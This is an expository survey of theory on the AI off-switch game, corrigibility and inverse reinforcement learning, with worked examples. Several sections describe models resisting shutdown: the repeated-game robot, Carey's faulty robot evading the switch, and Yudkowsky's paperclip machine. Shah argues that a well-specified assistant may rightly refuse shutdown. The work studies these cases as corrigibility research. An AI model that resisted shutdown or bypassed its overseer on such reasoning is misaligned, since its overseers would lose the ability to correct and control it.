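Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her overruling it had nothing to do with U. The first is what it gains because her decision does depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. If she chooses by tossing a coin, the first term vanishes and waiting costs the robot half of |μ|.

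A machine is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler barely understands what the switch is for, so it would be irresponsible to let the child decide whether to use it.

In the paper's calculations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants raises Δ, its incentive to defer, but also makes it less useful. The robot is most useful to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose among.

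Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions of the bell curve and the noisily rational formula. With only two options, any irrationality amounts to some probability of picking the worse one. They therefore model an erring human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite goal, and let the probability of error differ between good and bad actions. Their formula for the value of waiting implies that the robot should wait rather than act when the losses the human would prevent outweigh the gains she would block by mistake.

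This changes the conclusion of the first example. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise. The person always stops a bad action, but she also stops a good one a fifth of the time. She errs in 18 per cent of cases, while a robot that acted at once would err in only 10 per cent. Yet the expected value is 4 if the robot acts at once and 7.2 if it waits for her decision, because each of her errors forgoes a gain of 10, while each of the robot's causes a loss of 50. So a cautious overseer can keep control even if she errs more often than the robot.

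Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is odd to model a fallible person as someone who sometimes tries to make things worse. They also point out that the robot in that model never learns the person's preferences. In their version, she first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices and then decides whether to make a new recipe, stick to her usual one or ask her.

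The main result agrees with the original result. A robot that is uncertain should always defer to a rational person, and a robot that is certain should never defer to a person whose choices are noisy. When an uncertain robot faces a noisy person, whether it should defer depends on the specific numbers. The analysis also considers a person who chooses reliably unless two options are too close for her to tell apart. A robot that is certain then has a reason to overrule her only in the close cases.

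Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 such games, with 30 noisy choices in each message, and compared four robots that estimated the person's preferences in different ways. The robot that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. The three that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and made broadly similar decisions. The simulated people made the kind of errors the theory assumes, so the result concerns only the methods of estimation.

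### Repeated rounds and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, and the robot can ask the human without penalty. Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed both conditions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* and found that the robot could stop obeying.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left and has learned nothing about the other action. If the other action is worth +10 or −10 per round with equal chance, staying on and asking about it has an expected value of up to 495, while switching off is worth 0. So the robot ignores the instruction, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next one.

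Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she switches the robot off when she could have said "wait", a robot that trusts her judgement concludes that none of its other options is worth taking either.

Long plans pose a different problem. People find them hard to judge, and the more likely a person is to misjudge a plan, the less reason the robot has to defer to her. She could approve only plans that require the robot to check each small step with her, but a household robot that asks before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion is close to useless. One commenter on the post also doubted that people can judge small steps safely, since a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what they were for.

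If questions carry a penalty, even an ideal robot will sometimes act without asking. In the example with p at 0.95, asking a person who never errs gains only 0.5, so the robot should not ask if the interruption is a greater loss to her than that. Benavoli and colleagues prove the limiting case, that a robot certain of the person's tastes never defers when messages carry a penalty, however rational she is.

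The original game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as one move, but a robot that rinses a plate without permission may still stop when told to. Freedman and Gleave make this distinction, and note that the robots in their examples usually fail by pausing or waiting for more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with a plan the person has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating obedience to shutdown as a matter of degree.

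### When the machine knows things the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the person and the robot each see only part of the situation. They found that the robot may then act without giving even a perfectly rational person the chance to switch it off.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. An AI assistant writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

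| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she cannot tell which code it has written. She refuses on version 1.0, where saying yes yields −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it yields +2, so the expected value is 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old-version code immediately and asks only about new-version code, which raises the expected value to 7/4. Old-version code loses at most 1, and when the assistant does ask, she knows that the code is for the new version and could crash an old machine.

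One might expect the assistant to defer more if the person knew more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected value of 1. If she can see the full number, the best assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. She refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two, which raises the expected value to 4/3. Asking every time would yield only 7/6. With the full number, the pair can run the code in every case except the one that loses 5, but only if the assistant asks less often.

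Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, as can letting it send the person a short message. Only the extreme cases are simple. Always asking is optimal if the assistant knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, or can tell her everything it knows. The assistant never needs to ask if she knows nothing useful that it doesn't, for example because it has learned her preferences completely.

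The person gains from all this on average, by construction. Garber and colleagues still see reason to worry, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what she cares about. An assistant that bypasses her to increase the payoff could then be doing harm. They leave open how often situations like these examples arise outside the model.

### Errors in the machine's own model

A person usually needs an off switch because something has gone wrong with the machine. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the theorem fails in that situation because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the person's goal are correct.

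In his main example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers each equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the person's instructions. But both values are greater than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it stop, and it carries on even when the person orders it to shut down.

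The disaster happens 5 per cent of the time, when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and it contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off without the robot, whatever instructions she gives it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it does anything else, which gives an expected value of 0.9.

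The hard-coded switch works only if the robot cannot avoid situations where the person can use it. A faulty robot that expects 54 from the risky action will take a route around the switch if it finds one. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robot shut down too, so it does no work. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if the detour slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if the detour increases that reward even slightly.

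Carey's examples show that a machine's uncertainty is no protection if it leaves out the relevant possibility. He chose the numbers to make this point, so the examples do not show how common such errors would be. He concludes that the switch should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately. This module should keep working even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contains a serious mistake. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game, but did not build one.

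### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general objection about what an uncertain machine will do if it expects to become less uncertain. He calls it the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a machine that makes office supplies and gives equal weight to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

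1. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The machine infers that blue paperclips were wrong. Red paperclips and yellow staples remain, with equal probability.
2. Let 1 stand for the most the machine could achieve if it knew the right goal, and suppose that each product is worthless if people want the other. Picking one, or making half of each, is then worth 0.5.
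3. If the machine lets itself be switched off, people will pursue their own goal, less efficiently than the machine could. If it expects them to achieve 0.6, it prefers to be switched off. With more theories in play its own guess would be worth even less, so it would defer to even less competent people.
4. But the machine can also stay on, find out which product people want, and then make it. That is worth nearly 1, which beats being switched off.
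5. A machine that can foresee this will resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

After seeing all the evidence, the machine settles on the goal that its prior and behavioural model lead it to. In this example, it will learn the right product and colour from the three it considered, but it cannot learn that people never wanted office supplies in such quantities. It will then resist correction as a machine with a fixed objective would.

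If a designer tried to block the fourth step by making the machine believe that it cannot learn the goal by watching people, the machine would also lose its reason to defer to them in the third step. It deferred only because it expected their behaviour to follow the right goal, and if their behaviour does follow the goal, the machine can learn from it.

None of this contradicts Theorem 1, because in the off-switch game the robot can learn about U only by waiting for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, and note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The worked example above supports this, since the error rate at which the robot stops deferring falls towards zero as p approaches 1.

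Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that this objection is weak. They argue that if the machine's prior gives some weight to what people really want, and its behavioural model is accurate, then it is probably right that switching it off would be bad for people, and it serves them better by staying on. If it is wrong, the fault lies in the prior or the model, and a bad specification would threaten almost any other approach too. They therefore see the objection as being about misspecification and the difficulty of building capable machines that keep accurate track of their own uncertainty.

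Rohin Shah, who led the comparison of assistance with reward learning, goes further and accepts that a well-specified assistant may refuse to be switched off, much as good parents do not kill themselves because a toddler in a tantrum wishes them dead. He also expects such a machine to learn patiently, since it could spend centuries settling a single question about people's goals and still have a vast future to optimise. Shah regards assistance games as a mathematical description of what we would want from a machine, not a method for building one. He sees two serious obstacles. A small error in the behavioural model might lead to a disastrous goal, though he is unsure how likely that is. Developers also do not know how to train a large neural network to reason as the theory requires.

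In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Russell replies that a method for finding out what people want is progress even if nobody can write the answer down, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress for someone who can't do them in her head. He also maintains that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. It starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually. Yudkowsky agrees that learning preferences is easier than writing them down, but answers that this doesn't solve the off-switch problem. He argues that if the learning rule leads to the wrong goal, the machine will pursue that goal and resist correction.

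The two sides therefore reject different premises. Yudkowsky denies that anyone currently knows how to write a prior and a behavioural model that would lead a machine to the right goal. The defenders reject his assumption that the fully updated machine will have the wrong goal. Shah also denies that refusing to shut down is a failure in itself, and Russell denies that the prospect of learning more removes the reason to defer today.

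The defenders explain the failures better, because every version of the problem in which people come to harm involves a wrong prior or a wrong model. But many people who want machines to accept correction want it as protection against these errors, and Carey's two-action game with a faulty robot shows that uncertainty about the goal does not provide that protection.

### Putting deference ahead of other goals

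Machines could instead accept shutdown because their designers have made deference a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) takes this approach, using the definition of "corrigible" that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible machine shuts down when asked, does not interfere with the switch or press it itself, builds only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise pursues its task.

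Nayebi's machine adds up five scores, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the person's decision, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off
2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells her is true, −1 otherwise
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well various other aims could be achieved, compared with doing nothing
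5. The task itself, with a limit on how much it can be worth

The weights are far enough apart that gains on the lower-weighted scores can't make up for a loss of deference. Suppose deference has a weight of 7, truthfulness 4, low impact 3 and the task 1, with task rewards between −1 and 1. Acting without permission lowers the machine's total by 14 points, and the other three scores together can raise it by at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the machine waits for permission.

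Theorem 1 of that paper shows that in a single round of the partially observable game, every optimal policy waits for the person whenever it can, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. This holds whatever each side knows and however often she errs. The machine's deference does not depend on uncertainty, so it does not weaken as the machine learns. In the earlier example with p at 0.95 and a person who errs a tenth of the time, the machine would wait and accept 8.5 instead of 9. It would also ask about every mug, and in the file-deletion game it would always ask, giving up 3/4.

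Nayebi proves that an obedient machine is not necessarily beneficial, or vice versa. To show that people also gain from his machine, he has to assume that the overseer is vigilant, meaning that she switches it off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than stopping. He also assumes that switching it off at the outset would do no harm. In the off-switch game, the robot defers only if the person is reasonably rational. Nayebi's machine defers even if she is not, but its deference does any good only if she is.

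The guarantees weaken when the machine has learned only approximations of the five scores. In a single round, the chance that it acts without permission, lies or causes a harmful side effect is at most a constant times the size of the errors. This bound is useful when the errors are small, but a sign error like Carey's in the deference score would be far too large for it to be useful.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but only if each of three safety margins exceeds 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The smallest margin is less than the weight on low impact, while B is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The machine must therefore value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Even then, the bound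 on the chance of failure grows quickly with the number of rounds, and with γ at 0.1 it contains a factor of 11,111 after five rounds.

It is also impossible to check in general that a machine has kept these values. If an attacker may have rewritten it, no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will ever misbehave, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve in all cases. Nayebi proves that checking a limited number of future steps is feasible. He describes the framework as a guide to what developers should try to measure, and says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models, for which developers would still have to find ways to learn the five scores.

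## Theorems on what behaviour can reveal about preferences

The theorems on assistance and on the off switch assume that the machine interprets behaviour correctly. Shah's worry that a small error in the behavioural model might lead to a disastrous goal is partly a mathematical question. Researchers usually study it by assuming that a person's behaviour in every situation is known, and asking what the machine could infer from it about her reward function.

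Even with this much data, the machine can fail to infer what the person wants. Several reward functions may produce exactly the same behaviour. The machine may lack a model of how her preferences lead to her actions. Or it may have a model with a small error that causes a large error in the inferred goal.

### Different goals, same behaviour

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every step of a process that never ends. A less obvious change, *potential shaping*, moves reward from one step to another. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

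r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The person receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so the bonuses cancel along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never alters which policies are best, whatever the environment's transition rule.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner can have tea at once, grind beans, or leave the kitchen with nothing. After grinding the beans, she can brew coffee or leave. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 when the beans are ground and 0 otherwise.

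| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Have tea | 6 | 6 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 |
| Grind the beans | 0 | 4.5 |
| Brew the coffee | 10 | 5 |
| Leave after grinding | 0 | −5 |
| Total for grinding, then brewing | 9 | 9 |
| Total for grinding, then leaving | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the owner cares only about drinks, while under the shaped one she enjoys grinding beans and hates to waste them. Each course of action has the same total reward in both cases, so she behaves identically, and if she is noisily rational, she makes the same mistakes equally often.

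*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) determines how much ambiguity about a person's preferences remains under the three most common behavioural models. These are perfect rationality, noisy rationality and *maximum causal entropy*, in which a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. The bonus roughly models people's tendency to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin.

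Under either noisy model, behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its average reward unchanged. The machine can therefore work out how the person ranks all policies in that environment. A perfectly rational person's behaviour shows only which policies are best. If the owner always made coffee, the robot could not tell whether tea was worth 6 to her or 1. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she has tea about 5 per cent of the time, and the robot can work out the difference in value from that frequency.

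The ambiguity about outcomes matters when the environment changes. Suppose a button produces a latte or a black coffee with equal chance, and the owner's behaviour shows that pressing it is worth 2 to her. The latte could be worth 4 and the black coffee 0, or the other way round. If she buys a new machine that makes a latte 90 per cent of the time, pressing the button is worth 3.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

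Skalse and Abate prove that a learned reward function is not guaranteed to lead to good behaviour after the odds of different outcomes change, however small the change, because rewards can be arbitrarily extreme. Suppose a latte is worth 1,002 and a black coffee −998. The average is 2 at even odds, but 22 at 51 to 49 in favour of the latte. With the two values swapped, the average is still 2 at even odds, but −18 at 51 to 49. These values are unrealistic, and a prior that excluded them would remove the problem in this example. The theorem shows that guaranteeing transfer to a new environment requires some assumption about the reward function, not that transfer usually fails.

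Watching the same person in several environments also helps. If the robot observes the owner with both coffee machines, it learns that the average is 2 at even odds and 3.6 at 90 to 10. Only a latte worth 4 and a black coffee worth 0 fit both averages. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more general proof from 2022. If the transition rules of the observed environments are linearly independent (roughly, none is a combination of the others), the learned reward function transfers even when some ambiguity about it remains.

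Recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the shaping result back to econometrics in 2002, and proves that the ambiguity remains however rich the data. If rewards depend only on the state, however, and the transition rule meets a further condition, only an added constant is left undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a maximum-entropy policy π:

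r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

The paper also lets r, π and ν change over time. Any function ν is allowed, so a machine needs further assumptions to reach a single answer. The paper makes assumptions about the sparsity and rank of the reward.

### When the machine does not know how a person chooses

In all these results the machine knows the behavioural model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the case where the machine has to infer the model and the reward function together.

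A person can be described as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The planner, or behavioural model, contains all her rationality and biases. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π. The machine is assumed to know π and the environment perfectly, so it could learn nothing more by watching her.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

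Consider a person who always takes the cake when she could have had a salad. Each of these pairs predicts her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes the cake whatever she wants | Zero for everything | It makes no difference what she eats |
| Greedy: takes whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She should have cake |
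| Anti-greedy: takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She should have anything but cake |
| Weak-willed: gives in to sweet food within reach | High for eating healthily | Someone should move the cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs *degenerate*, and a machine can construct them for any policy. The greedy pair seems sensible in this example but becomes absurd over a lifetime, because it implies that everything the person does, including mistyping a password, is exactly what she wanted.

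Observing a person in more environments does not help when her planner is unknown, because an anti-greedy planner fits her behaviour equally well in all of them. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing a person under every possible transition rule would remove all ambiguity about her rewards except shifts and rescaling, but their result assumes that she acts optimally. Asking her what she wants does not avoid the theorem either, because her answer is another action produced by the same unknown planner.

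Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted rewards to a machine that acts in this state of ignorance. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the right food is worth 1 to the person and the wrong food −1. Serving the wrong one then has a regret of 2, the maximum. A machine that always serves cake risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever food she wants, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

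### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same remedy, measuring the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They found that simplicity favours the wrong pairs:

1. Applying p to R produces the policy, so a program that describes any fitting pair needs only a short addition to produce the policy.
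2. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The same method yields an opposite, (−p, −R), for every sensible pair (p, R). The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs predict the same behaviour, and the program for (−p, −R) is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a person's reward function from its negative.

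Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and a person may change her mind after hearing an argument. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's initial probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. No observation can change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

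Parts of this argument are only semi-formal. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are complex, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that writes the sensible pair as a single 0 and needs enormous programs for all the others. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like flipping a sign take only a short program, but how short is a matter of intuition. The result about reversed goals is the hardest to reject, because it relies on no conjecture and requires only a language in which sign changes take short programs.

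Yet people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not drawn from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A machine also cannot simply adopt a person's own account of her values, because that account can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

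Evidence from inside a person's head might help, as they illustrate with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob could beat her with only one unlikely hand, but he is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her action is the same either way, but the calculation behind it is different. Even so, interpreting that calculation would require assumptions about what each part of it stood for.

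Armstrong and Mindermann's framework also covers people whom a machine has influenced. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, the machine can conclude either that she wanted it or that the advert overrode her preferences, because both explanations fit her behaviour. They add that if a person is not fully rational, a machine that maximised her true reward would gain by taking control of her choices.

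### When the behavioural model is nearly right

Designers avoid this ignorance by assuming a behavioural model. No simple model matches people exactly, so in practice designers need to know how much a mismatch matters.

Suppose a machine assumes that a person with reward function R follows model f, but she actually follows g. From her behaviour, g(R), the machine infers a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to this error if the inferred reward function is always equivalent to R. They also require that f can account for any behaviour g produces, and that the inferred reward function is equivalent to R when the person does follow f. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

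| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None; even a correct model almost never reveals the ranking |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the best action stays the most likely in every state and every action has some chance | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

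Assuming the wrong β can badly distort the rewards a robot infers from a single observed action, such as a person getting a cup of coffee, but with unlimited data the error only rescales the inferred rewards.

Noisy rationality therefore tolerates considerable error, as long as people choose the best option more often than any other. A dieter who eats cake most days breaks this condition.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has the original reward function and a γ of 0.9, but the robot assumes 0.5. From how often she has tea, it correctly infers that grinding and then brewing is worth 3 more to her than tea. If it also takes tea to be worth 6 and brewing 10, coffee must be worth 9 in total. But at a γ of 0.5, brewing one step later is worth only 5, so the robot attributes the other 4 to grinding and concludes that she enjoys it.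 If the kettle breaks and she can have neither tea nor coffee, the robot will still grind beans for her, even though grinding alone is worth nothing to her.

The mistake did no harm before the kettle broke. A robot that planned with the same wrong γ would also value coffee at 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so its two errors would cancel and it would still prefer coffee to tea. The mistake matters when the kitchen changes or another system uses the learned reward function with a different γ.

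According to Skalse and Abate, even a tiny error in γ can lead to a large error in the reward function. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small value means that optimising one instead of the other never loses much. They find that no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however close the assumed γ is to the true one, and two reward functions that far apart have almost nothing in common.

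The cause is potential shaping, which cancels only at the γ used to define it. At γ = 0.9, the original and shaped rewards in the kitchen both favour coffee over tea. At γ = 0.5, the original reward favours tea by 6 to 5, and the shaped one favours coffee by 7 to 6. If the assumed γ differs from the true one, no γ used to compare reward functions can match both. A wrong transition rule has the same effect, because shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes cancel only under the right probabilities.

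People may not have a single discount factor. Many psychologists think hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise.

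A machine that assumed perfect rationality and a constant discount factor would have to infer that she likes buying memberships. Even a correct model of her discounting wouldn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that for people with any non-exponential discounting, IRL generally cannot extract enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. It is also unclear which policy should count as correct, since her preferences at the gym door conflict with those she had at home.

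Another of their theorems shows that no continuous behavioural model is robust to even arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from estimating a policy from a limited sample. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes. Such a person behaves almost identically to someone with exactly the opposite preferences, so a slight error can make the machine confuse them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that reward functions this close to indifference are unlikely in practice, so the result is less worrying than it sounds.

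### When the machine is wrong about the options

A machine can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

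To measure the effect, they simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred her reward function as if she had picked from a different set. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the right set, so a negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
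|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly the wrong ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Partly the wrong ones | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not matter. The robot did best when it assumed too many options and the best option was actually available, but the gain of 0.04 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.49. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from either set, and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse, these gains and losses cancel exactly.

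In the worst case, regret reached 24.7. Suppose a person who dislikes lava and long journeys can demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava, and she picks the slightly better one. The robot does not know about the other bad route and thinks she could have taken several shorter ones with less lava. Her choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had, so it concludes that she likes lava and long journeys.

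Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst case less likely. This reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, as the robot in the peanut example assumes too many options and still draws the wrong conclusion. The advice is also based on tests in small grids, where the researchers mostly chose the sets of options at random. In one further test they used a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.67.

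### Ways around the results

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few modest normative assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to learn preferences. Designers can state such assumptions openly. For example, the table of tolerated errors shows that if designers assume only that the action a person takes most often in each situation is the best one for her, the machine can identify her best policy without knowing anything else about her mistakes. This assumption rules out both the indifferent planner and the anti-greedy one.

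But it also implies that cake is best for the person who always takes it. To help the dieter, designers would have to assume that giving in to temptation is a mistake. She might disagree, and if they state the assumption, she can at least object to it.

Another approach is to use tasks where the designer already knows the reward, such as a game played for points. A machine can use these tasks to learn a person's planner, including how she makes mistakes, and then use it to interpret her behaviour in other settings. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because the known rewards are information beyond her behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps in 2019 and found significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. The approach also depends on the normative assumption that she wants the points and makes the same kinds of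 mistake in other settings. If the game bores her, the machine will mistake her lack of interest for poor planning.

A machine may not need the exact reward function to find a good policy. If the behavioural model is correct and the environment stays the same, the remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is best. But it can matter in a new environment, and researchers often learn a reward function, instead of copying behaviour, because they want a machine that can outperform people or work in places where nobody has shown it what to do.

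*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) adopts this weaker aim for games in which one player responds to another's policy. It looks for a reward function that would lead to approximately the same responses, rather than the responding player's exact one. In some games, there is a limit to how accurately even this can be done, whatever policy the other player uses to draw out information.

Skalse and Abate recommend testing learned reward functions carefully, combining IRL with other sources of data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward. A robot that considered several values of γ might have asked its owner before grinding beans when the kettle was broken. But even a cautious robot needs assumptions about which reward functions are possible, because if it cannot rule any out, the half-maximal regret bound applies to its policy too.

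## Theorems on learning from comparisons and from many people

Developers of language models seldom have to guess which options a person was choosing from, because they show a rater two replies and ask which is better. They still need a behavioural model to turn the rater's answers into rewards, and nearly all use the noisily rational rule.

### The Bradley-Terry model

With only two options, a and b, the rule becomes

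P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952.

Fitting a reward function uses this formula in reverse. With β at 1, if raters prefer the first reply in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the gap in reward that makes this result most probable is log(73/27), or about 1. With many replies, the computer adjusts the reward model to make all the recorded choices together as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all comparisons. The reward model computes its scores from the text, so it can also score replies that no rater has seen.

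### How many comparisons, and of what

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the case where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fitted weights is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the bound. The number γ gets smaller as the possible rewards get further apart, because a rater who nearly always prefers one reply reveals little about how much better it is. If the largest possible reward rises from 1 to 5, the same bound requires about 875 times as many comparisons.

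The bound measures error only along the differences between replies that raters compared. If raters never compare replies that differ in politeness, the fitted weight on politeness could be anything.

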